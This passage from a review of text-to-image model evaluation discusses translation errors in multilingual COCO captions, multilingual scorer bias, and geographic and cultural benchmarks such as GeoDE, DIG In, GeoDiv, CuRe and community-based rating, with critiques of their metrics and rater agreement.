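| table | Chinese | means a table of data | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| rock | Japanese | means rock music | +0.10 | −0.03 |
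| bike | Japanese | means "motorcycle" | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The corrections helped AltDiffusion much more, since a better word makes little difference to a model that can't use the language. The exception is "bike", for which AltDiffusion drew motorcycles before the correction and bicycles after it, but the score barely moved because CLIP represents the two similarly. Comparing images therefore avoids the scorer's language problems but can miss real mistakes.

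The errors made the test's results wrong for particular words but hardly affected the comparison between languages. Added together, the printed changes for all the questioned words shift AltDiffusion's average over the 193 nouns by less than 0.01 in each language.

The choice between correct translations can change a model's score. When Saxon and colleagues replaced the Spanish "pájaro" with "ave", which also means bird, Stable Diffusion 1.4's score fell by 0.44 and AltDiffusion's by only 0.02. For PaMuk-Bench, three Romanian reviewers each checked the same 100 prompts. Any two of them ended up with identical wording for only 42% of the prompts on average, though the meanings were nearly the same. Using one translation per caption therefore adds some noise to the scores, especially for a model that handles the language poorly.

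Whole captions should cause fewer translation errors than single words, because a caption about plates on a table makes it clear that the table is furniture. But Li and colleagues found misspelled English captions in COCO, including one about an "airplane with a striped tale". A translator who doesn't notice the mistake could use the word for "story" instead of the word for "tail".

#### The image model

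When a model can't use a word, it may draw something else. DALL-E Mega drew people for the Japanese word for dog, and DALL-E 2 drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for eye. In the Hebrew case, as with the Finnish forests, the model seems to have drawn something it associates with the language.

Saxon and colleagues found a way to tell whether a model can use a language at all. They took correct translations in German, Indonesian and Hebrew, replaced each with words for other things, and measured how much the images improved when they put the right word back. In Indonesian, for example, they replaced the word for "eye" with "guru", which means teacher. When the model already did well in a language, the images improved in step with the correction. If the right and wrong words give equally bad images, better translations won't help.

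#### The scorer

A scorer may also do worse in other languages. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tested this with 953 image pairs, each made up of a COCO photograph and an edited copy. In one pair, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in the original and a giraffe in the copy, and the two captions differ only in the animal. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 languages. A network gets a pair right only if it matches both images to the right captions and both captions to the right images.

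| Network | English | German | Hindi | Japanese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 Base | 71.9% | 68.6% | 50.1% | 45.0% | 33.9% |
| MEXMA-SigLIP 2 | 67.8% | 68.7% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 56.9% | 58.1% | 52.3% | 51.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3 VL | 72.3% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 50.4% |

The SigLIP networks work like CLIP, while Gemma and Qwen are language models that can answer questions about images. The language models took a harder test, because they had to be right with the options in both orders. SigLIP 2 Base is more accurate than MEXMA-SigLIP 2 in English, but MEXMA-SigLIP 2 is clearly the better scorer for comparing languages, because its accuracy hardly depends on the language.

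Manea and colleagues also gave the networks a correct caption in another language and a wrong one in English. Most tended to choose the English caption. This bias was strongest in Gemma 3 and weakest in Qwen 3 VL. A network with this bias could give a good image a lower score for its correct Hindi caption than for a wrong English one, so a text-to-image model's English and Hindi scores could differ even when its images are equally good.

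In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025) report more encouraging results. They machine-translated captions that people had already rated, discarded poor translations, and found that versions of CLIPScore based on multilingual CLIP networks still agreed well with the ratings in every language tested. Both findings can be true, because agreement with people in Hindi means only that the scorer ranks good Hindi captions above bad ones. Comparing languages also requires a 0.7 in Hindi to be as good as a 0.7 in English, which this agreement doesn't establish.

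### Separating the errors

A tester can separate the errors by generating images from each English caption and its translation, then scoring every image against both texts. The figures in this table are invented, and we assume for now that the translations are correct.

| Images generated from | Score against the English caption | Score against the Hindi caption |
|---|---|---|
| English captions | 0.78 | 0.66 |
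| Hindi captions | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Most researchers would report 0.78 for English and 0.58 for Hindi and attribute the whole difference of 0.20 to the image model, which accounts for only 0.08 of it. That is the difference that remains when the scorer uses the English caption for both sets of images. The other 0.12 comes from the scorer, which gives the same English-prompted images 0.78 with the English caption and 0.66 with the Hindi one. Real figures won't add up this exactly.

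When an image model is tested on COCO captions translated into Hindi, a low score may come from the image model or from the scorer, the model that rates how well each image fits its caption. To measure only the image model's part, a tester can score every image against the original English caption. The tester can also check the scorer without generating any images, by having it score COCO's photographs against their captions in both languages, since each photograph should fit its caption equally well in either one.

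To get a baseline, the tester can also pair each image generated from a Hindi prompt with the English caption of a different photograph and average the scores. If the correct pairs score hardly any higher, the model isn't using the Hindi text, and there is no point in correcting the translations.

When COCO's English captions are translated to test a model in another language, bilingual speakers should check a random sample of the translations. The tester corrects any mistakes, regenerates the images from the corrected captions and scores them against the English originals. The change in the sample's average score estimates how much translation mistakes affected the result. Checking only low-scoring captions would bias this estimate, because it would correct mistakes that lowered the score and leave those that happened to raise it.

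Lyu and colleagues note that commercial systems can revise a prompt without the user's knowledge before generating an image. Some of the errors attributed to the image model may therefore come from that revision. If the revision includes a translation into English, this test counts translation mistakes against the system, which is reasonable because users would get the same images.

### What speakers of different languages mention

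Even perfect translations of COCO captions contain only what English speakers chose to describe. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) studied captions that speakers of seven languages wrote for the same images. GPT-4 translated the captions into English, and another program listed the objects, attributes and relations in each. On average, sets of captions from three languages mentioned 46% more objects and 66% more relations between objects than sets from a single language. Captions in any two languages had only 63% of their objects in common.

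The 46% may be too high. The captions come from Crossmodal-3600, which has only two English captions per image, so some of the extra objects may come from having a third caption. Comparing English with Japanese avoids this problem because almost every image has two captions in both languages. The Japanese captions still mentioned 32% more objects per image than the English ones (3.41 versus 2.59).

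If STAIR's captions differ from COCO's in the same way, a model has to draw more for a Japanese prompt than for an English one. It could then score lower in Japanese only because the task was harder. A tester can check for this difference by counting the objects mentioned in a sample of captions from each set.

*Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) changes the photographs as well as the captions. The researchers chose 36 languages, including Swahili, Maori and Cusco Quechua, and looked for 100 photographs from places where people speak each one. They used the locations stored in the image files of Open Images, a large public collection. This method failed for Hindi because the photographs from the region had already been assigned to Bengali and Telugu, so all 100 Hindi images could come from anywhere in the world.

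The annotators wrote captions in their own languages instead of translating English ones. They first rated computer-generated English captions for 15 images, to learn what a good description looks like, then described the same images with the English captions hidden. For a photograph of old racing cars, a Spanish caption gives the number on one car and a Thai caption mentions convertibles. Neither detail appears in the two English captions. English probably still had some influence, because the sample captions followed COCO's style and every annotator had to read English well.

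All 3,600 photographs have captions in all 36 languages, so a tester can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the place. If a model does badly on Swahili captions for photographs from Swahili-speaking areas, the tester can try the English captions for the same photographs. If the model does badly on those too, the scenes are at least part of the problem. If it does well, the Swahili text is the more likely cause, although the two captions may describe different things. A hundred photographs per language are far too few for FID, so people who know the region should judge the images.

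## Tests for places and cultures outside COCO's range

Most of COCO's photographs come from North America and Europe, so anyone who wants to say that a model works well elsewhere needs another test, chosen to fit the specific claim. Prompts that name an ordinary object and a place, usually used with photographs from that place, test whether a model can draw everyday objects, such as stoves and cars, as they look in different regions. Prompts that name objects specific to a culture, such as banku, a kind of dumpling from Ghana, test whether the model knows those objects. Prompts that don't mention a place test whether the model treats one country as the default.

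Success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on the others. A model could draw accurate Nigerian kitchens on request and still draw an American kitchen whenever the prompt doesn't name a place.

### Photographs of everyday objects

Web collections contain what people chose to upload. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues instead built *GeoDE* (2023) by paying more than 4,500 people to photograph objects around them, at a cost of $1.08 per image. It contains 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, houses and bags, divided roughly equally among Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, South-East Asia and West Asia. Three or four countries supply most of the images in each region. Most of those from the Americas come from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, so GeoDE can't show whether a model's images look like the United States.

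Each photograph in GeoDE had to show a single object, sharp and unobstructed, filling at least a quarter of the picture. Such photographs are close to the iconic pictures that COCO's creators removed. Contributors also had to avoid photographing people, so GeoDE can't be used to test how a model portrays them.

Dollar Street is smaller, with 38,479 images from 63 countries, but it records each household's income. Its professional and volunteer photographers deliberately visited poor and remote places, so its pictures of Africa differ from GeoDE's. This difference can reverse a test result.

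### DIG In: realism, variety and match by region

In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) used GeoDE and Dollar Street to test five image generators. They selected 180 photographs of each of 27 objects per region from GeoDE, or 29,160 in all, and generated the same number of images with each model. They selected 95 objects from Dollar Street. They tried three prompt wordings: the object alone ("car"), the object with a region ("car in Africa"), and the object with a country.

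The method has three indicators. The Region Indicator compares all of a region's generated images with its photographs, and the Object-Region Indicator does the same for one object at a time. Both measure realism by precision. For variety they use coverage, which is based on the same spheres around the real photographs:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{real photographs with a generated image in their sphere}}{\text{all real photographs}}$$

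Suppose 60 of 100 real stoves in West Asia are flat gas cooktops and 40 are freestanding. A model that draws only convincing freestanding stoves could have 100% precision but at most about 40% coverage. Hall and colleagues preferred coverage to recall because a few strange generated images can inflate recall by enlarging the area treated as covered.

The third indicator, Object Consistency, uses CLIPScore to check whether the object appears in the image. It compares the image with the word "stove", without the region, so CLIP's associations with West Asia affect the score less. The indicator is the 10th-percentile score for each object, because most failures were among the lowest-scoring images.

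When the prompt named no place, precision and coverage were similar across regions. When it named one, images for Africa, East Asia and West Asia scored worse on GeoDE than those for Europe and the Americas. Generated images of cars in Africa almost all showed boxy off-road vehicles in rural or desert settings, which are rare among GeoDE's photographs. One model drew West Asian stoves as round basins of coal. A single model's precision for stoves differed by up to 70% between regions.

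Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to have lower precision and coverage than version 1.5. Hall and colleagues suggest that extra training on attractive pictures made its images less like ordinary photographs. A version of 2.1 offered through a paid service was worst overall and often drew scenery instead of the object.

For Africa, the results depended on the reference photographs. Adding the region to the prompt lowered most models' scores on GeoDE but raised them on Dollar Street, probably because Dollar Street has more of the poor, rural settings that the models drew. A tester who used only Dollar Street could have concluded that the stereotypes were accurate. Using both datasets is safer, as is reporting which African settings the photographs show.

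### Do rankings from COCO hold on GeoDE?

*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct check. It tests Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL Turbo, a fast model trained to imitate XL, on both datasets.

A model's scores depend heavily on its settings, so the researchers tried many guidance strengths. On COCO they also varied how strictly CLIP filtered the images. They kept the settings on the Pareto front, which are those that no other setting of any model beats on two measures at once. For example, if one setting scores 85 for match and 50 for variety, another that scores 84 and 45 is off the front, but a third that scores 90 and 40 stays on it because its match score is higher.

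The researchers measured how well each image matched its prompt by using questions about the image, much as TIFA does. On GeoDE, the questions covered only whether the object was present. They measured realism and variety in two ways. They used precision and recall to compare whole sets of images, with one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions. They also compared images that shared a prompt, with ten images for each of 5,000 captions, using DreamSim, a network whose similarity scores roughly match human judgments. On GeoDE, they used 180 images for each of 162 combinations of object and region for both methods.

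| Best model for | COCO | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| match to the prompt | XL | XL Turbo |
| realism, by precision | XL Turbo | 1.5 in most regions |
| realism, by DreamSim | XL | XL in Africa, XL Turbo in Europe and South-East Asia |
| variety among images for one prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The ranking for realism, measured by precision, changed most between COCO and GeoDE. XL Turbo, the newest type of model in the study, had the highest precision on COCO, but the oldest model was usually the most realistic on GeoDE. The model with the highest recall also changed in at least one region. Version 2.1 had the highest recall on COCO, but another model must have had higher recall in Europe, because the model with the highest recall is always on the Pareto front for match and recall, and version 2.1 was not on it there.

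The broad pattern was the same on both datasets. The older models produced more varied images, and the newer ones followed prompts better. Realism and prompt match tended to rise together, and both usually fell somewhat as variety increased.

COCO also couldn't show how the models' results differed between regions. Africa and West Asia had the worst trade-offs. Stable Diffusion XL brought Africa's results for match and variety closer to those of Europe and the Americas, but XL Turbo lost most of that improvement. A developer who made a model faster and checked it only on COCO could easily miss such a loss.

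Geography may not explain all the changes in ranking. COCO prompts are sentences about busy scenes, while the GeoDE prompts are phrases about one object, and the photographs differ in the same way. XL Turbo might be better at drawing single objects than XL. To separate the two effects, a tester could write COCO-style captions for photographs from many regions, or compare COCO with GeoDE's European images alone. The study also covers only one family of models, the newest from 2023. It is good evidence that COCO rankings can fail elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current systems.

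### GeoDiv: a 2026 test without reference photographs

Reference photographs limit a test to the objects and countries that somebody has photographed. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, avoid this by having AI models describe the generated images. Language models write questions about each object, such as what a house is made of, with a list of possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret pictures, then answers them for every image. The score for each question depends on how evenly the answers are spread:

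$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{K - 1}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of images with answer $i$, and $K$ is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 88% of British houses were brick. If the rest were all stone and the question had four possible answers, $H$ would be 0.37 and the diversity score 0.15.

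Gemini also rates each image from 1 to 5 on affluence (impoverished to luxurious) and on how well maintained the object looks. The test covered 10 objects in 16 countries. Each of four models generated 250 images for every object-country pair, for a total of 160,000.

In GeoDiv's tests, the images for India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average affluence score of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Across the models, 77% of images of cars in Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those for the United States showed paved roads. FLUX.1-dev made nearly everything look prosperous and new, averaging 4.73 out of 5 for maintenance, but its images varied little. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest model tested, scored highest for variety of objects, at 0.51, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored lowest, at 0.40. This agrees with the loss of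 variety that Astolfi and colleagues found, but GeoDiv doesn't include COCO captions, so it doesn't repeat their comparison.

A model can score low on diversity and still be accurate. Most British houses are brick, so a model that drew equal numbers in brick, stone, wood and concrete would score higher but be less accurate. GeoDE's real photographs scored 0.60 for variety of objects, while the generated images averaged 0.44. For backgrounds, the scores were 0.42 and 0.31. The models therefore seem to produce too little variety, although these averages don't show whether that is true for a particular object in a particular country.

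In a check on 240 questions, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 86% of the time. Its affluence ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of people from the countries shown. But the researchers couldn't find raters for Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody from either country checked the affluence scores behind one of the paper's main results.

GeoDiv is the most detailed of these tests from 2026, but the newest models it covers date from 2024. Lyu and colleagues' study of social values used more recent systems but didn't examine everyday objects. GeoDiv's questions and code are public, so a tester can apply them to a current model, preferably alongside GeoDE photographs.

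### Objects specific to a culture

Cars exist everywhere, so a model can draw an acceptable "car in Ghana" with very little knowledge of Ghana. CUBE (Kannen et al., 2024) uses 1,000 objects that require more knowledge, drawn from the cuisine, landmarks and art of eight countries. It also measures variety by estimating how many distinct kinds of image a set contains, giving more weight to images that people are likely to prefer.

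*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) covers more countries with fewer objects. Its 300 artifacts come from 64 countries and are split evenly among food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. The artifacts and their categories come from Wikimedia's public database. Banku, for example, is in the category "dumpling", along with Polish pierogi and Indian modak.

#### Giving the model more information

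*CuRe* tests how much information a prompt must include for a model to draw something correctly. In one example, the prompt "banku" produced a picture of a bank. Adding Ghana produced a man, and the model drew food only when the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling. Even then, a Ghanaian rater would see a generic dumpling rather than banku.

One score compares the images made from the name alone with images made from the category alone:

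$$s(\text{name}) = \text{sim}(\text{images of "banku"},\ \text{images of "dumpling"})$$

Here sim is the similarity of the images' features. The score was 0.83 for pierogi and 0.49 for banku, which suggests that the model knew pierogi were dumplings but didn't know that about banku. A second score measures the change when the prompt adds the category:

$$\Delta = 0.5 + s(\text{name and category}) - s(\text{name})$$

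If adding "a type of dumpling" raised banku's similarity from 0.49 to 0.80, $\Delta$ would be 0.81. If it raised pierogi's from 0.83 to 0.85, $\Delta$ would be only 0.52. A high $\Delta$ means the model depended on the added description. Neither score requires real photographs, so both are easy to compute.

But a model that drew the same generic dumpling for "banku", "pierogi" and "dumpling" would do very well on both scores, despite getting wrong the details that make banku Ghanaian.

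#### Agreement with people from the country

To check the scores, Rege and colleagues hired three nationals of each country who also identified with its culture. These raters judged, among other things, how similar an image was to four real examples and how likely they were to find such an image in their country. The table shows the correlations between the scores and the ratings for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A good $\Delta$ should correlate negatively with the ratings, because a large change is a bad sign.

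| Automatic score | Similar to real examples | Likely to be found in the country |
|---|---|---|
| similarity to real photographs | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| $\Delta$ when the prompt adds the category | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| match to name, category and country | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| match to name only | 0.35 | 0.18 |

According to the paper's abstract, its scores have much stronger correlations than earlier ones. That is true for some earlier scores. For this model, scores that only use CLIP-type networks to check whether an image is relevant to a country had almost no correlation with similarity to real examples. But in the table, comparing the images with real photographs worked better than either of the new scores. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, $\Delta$ had almost no relationship with the ratings, perhaps because the model had learned too little about the categories for extra information to help.

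All the similarity and text-matching scores were poor predictors of whether an image belonged in the rater's country, with no correlation above 0.28 across three image models. Rege and colleagues also confirmed a pattern seen with CUBE, that images with higher variety scores tend to get lower ratings from people. A model that hasn't learned what an object looks like can produce variety by drawing something different each time.

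*CuRe*'s list of artifacts is therefore more useful than its automatic scores for testing claims about cultural objects. A tester can generate images from the artifacts' names alone, generate another set with the category and country added to each prompt, and have people who know the objects judge both sets.

### Variety when no place is named

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used five models, including Qwen-Image and HiDream-I1, to generate images of subjects such as a chef, a farmer, or a bride and groom. Each prompt named one of six countries or no country. The prompts without a country make this test the closest to a COCO test, since COCO captions rarely name a place. The researchers grouped the images by their CLIP features and measured how similarly each country's images were spread over the groups.

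Images without a named country were most similar to those for the United States, with a score of 0.892. Images for China and Korea were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888, and those for Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.864. The paper concludes that the models treat America as the default. Its examples support this, since the brides, chefs and farmers with no country specified look nearly the same as the American ones. The 0.892 score is harder to interpret because the method reduces CLIP's features to two dimensions before grouping them, which discards most of the detail, and because CLIP itself may confuse Chinese and Korean scenes.

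Hall and colleagues reached a different result with objects. Their images for prompts like "car" and "stove" were not especially similar to any one region's photographs. Both findings can be true, because GeoDE has hardly any photographs from the United States and it is harder to identify a country from a bag than from a wedding. A model may therefore default to one country for some subjects but not for others.

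To check whether a model defaults to scenes from one country, a tester can generate perhaps 20 images for each of 50 COCO captions. People from several countries then rate how likely they would be to find each scene in their own country, a question taken from *CuRe*. If Americans give much higher ratings than Indians or Nigerians, the model favours scenes familiar to Americans, a bias that FID on COCO would hardly penalise.

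### Can a country stand for a culture?

Nearly all these tests sort images by country or region. *CAIRE* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) argues that culture also varies with religion, ethnicity, class and city, and that one object can belong to several cultures. Glazed azulejo tiles, for example, are relevant to Portugal, Spain, Brazil, Morocco and Mexico. *When Cultures Meet* (Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) says that most tests assume one culture per picture, so it tests scenes that combine cultures, such as a Vietnamese girl at the Golden Gate Bridge.

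*Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) raises the deeper objection that many tests stop at naming an object and don't cover who uses it, on what occasion or what it means. The paper is about models that interpret pictures, but the point also applies to image generators. For example, a model could draw an accurate wedding dress on a woman shopping for vegetables and still pass a test of object knowledge.

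Testers use countries largely because photographs often come with a location and survey companies can recruit by nationality. *CAIRE* lets the user supply other labels, such as religions or the cities of Indonesia, and an AI model rates the image's relevance to each from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.56 for generated images and 0.66 for real ones. However, the researchers knew only the raters' countries, so this comparison tested only country labels. For the finer labels, GPT-4o supplied the answers, with Wikipedia as a check.

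A country is a reasonable unit for testing images of stoves and roads, as long as the tester describes the results as applying to a country, not a culture. It is often too coarse a unit for clothes, ceremonies and food.

### Who can judge authenticity?

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, set out to build a checklist for cultural accuracy. They held three workshops with 34 people from many countries, mostly experts in related subjects, and several participants warned against a universal test. The researchers dropped the checklist and developed a method in which members of a culture evaluate images of it.

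The evaluators first write down who they are and what shapes their view. They agree on prompts as a group, and each evaluator notes what a good image should and should not contain before seeing any. The evaluators then generate at least three images per prompt, rate each one separately, and discuss the results. The ratings cover whether the image is believable, whether it is stereotyped or demeaning, and how the evaluator feels about it.

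Kiden and colleagues tested Gemini with 13 prompts for each of eight countries, which gave 312 images. Members of the research team and 16 other people rated the images of their own countries. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and considered half of those demeaning, but the ratings differed sharply between countries. Swiss evaluators found a stereotype in every image but considered none demeaning, because the pictures matched the way Switzerland presents itself to tourists. Ugandans called 60% of theirs demeaning, partly because the model drew grass-thatched huts and rural poverty even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala.

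People within a group disagreed as well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level, averaged 0.53 for Pakistan, 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria. A Swiss German evaluator noticed that some supposedly Swiss clothes were Bavarian lederhosen, but the French-speaking Swiss evaluators missed this. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture of a Nigerian person demeaning, but the two men did not.

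A developer could object that groups of three or four are too small to rank models, and Kiden and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were too small for firm statistical conclusions. They also accept that benchmarks get companies to fix faults. But the disagreement is a problem for benchmarks too, because *CuRe* also relies on three raters per country. If three Nigerians can disagree this much, their average depends as much on who happened to take part as on the model.

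More raters would make the average steadier, but the average could still hide a real difference between city and rural raters, or between those living in the country and those abroad. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, also warn that people in different regions interpret the same rating criteria differently. It works best to have a small group first find out what goes wrong, such as clothes from the wrong country, and then have a larger panel count how often each model makes each mistake. The tester should report the spread of answers along with the average.

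### Does naming a country invite stereotypes?

Naming a place in the prompt may itself change the picture. People usually mention where something is only when it is unusual or important, so a traveller or a charity is more likely to caption a photograph "car in Nigeria" than someone who lives there. Hall and colleagues suggest that models learn to exaggerate places from such captions. Irish evaluators in Kiden and colleagues' study suspected something similar when Gemini, asked for a birthday party in Ireland, drew leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags, as though someone had requested an Irish-themed party.

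If so, these tests partly measure the wording. There is some evidence for this. In *DIG In*, naming a country instead of a region made the images more varied in most regions for all but one model. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024), which scores the object and its background separately, found that phrases like "European car" worked better than "car in Europe". The new wording increased the variety of backgrounds by 52% in the region that had done worst.

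Still, the stereotypes also appear in ordinary use. Someone in Lagos who wants a picture of a local street may have to name the city, because the model would otherwise draw another country, and then gets the exaggerated picture. This failure counts against the model even if a better phrase would avoid it. The wording matters more when a tester compares models, since a particular phrase may affect one model more than another. Testing two or three phrasings and reporting each result would show whether the ranking depends on the wording.

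### Can scorers trained on Western data grade these images?

DIG In takes its features from Inception-v3, which was trained on ImageNet's mostly Western photographs. CLIP has a similar weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 85.8% of GeoDE's objects from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. It identified 95% of stoves in the Americas but only 67% in East Asia. A generator that drew an accurate East Asian stove could therefore get a lower CLIPScore than one that drew a Mexican stove instead.

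Rege and colleagues add that scorers and generators are often trained on the same web images. If those images include too few pictures of banku, the scorer may give a high score to an incorrect picture of it.

In *Exposing Blindspots*, researchers had models edit pictures five times in a row to make them more typical of a country. CLIPScore stayed level or rose slightly, while ratings from people in those countries fell sharply. Scores from a newer method, which looks up Wikipedia articles and uses questions about the image, fell along with the ratings. This method picked the same best version as the raters 73.8% of the time and the same worst version 83.7% of the time. However, because the ratings fell with repeated editing, always choosing the original as best and the fifth edit as worst might have done nearly as well.

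Some tests rely less on the scoring model's knowledge of a place. GeoDiv uses only general questions, such as whether a road is paved, which need little local knowledge to answer. DIG In leaves the place out of the text it gives to CLIP. Scorers like CAIRE use reference articles, so they depend less on what the network learned in training, although those articles may also lack detail on less documented cultures.

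As with translated captions, a tester can first check the scorer on real photographs, here from GeoDE. If the scorer gives real stoves from East Asia lower scores than real stoves from Europe, a similar gap between generated stoves is no evidence against the generator. For objects like banku, where few suitable photographs exist and the details matter most, people who know the object have to judge the images.
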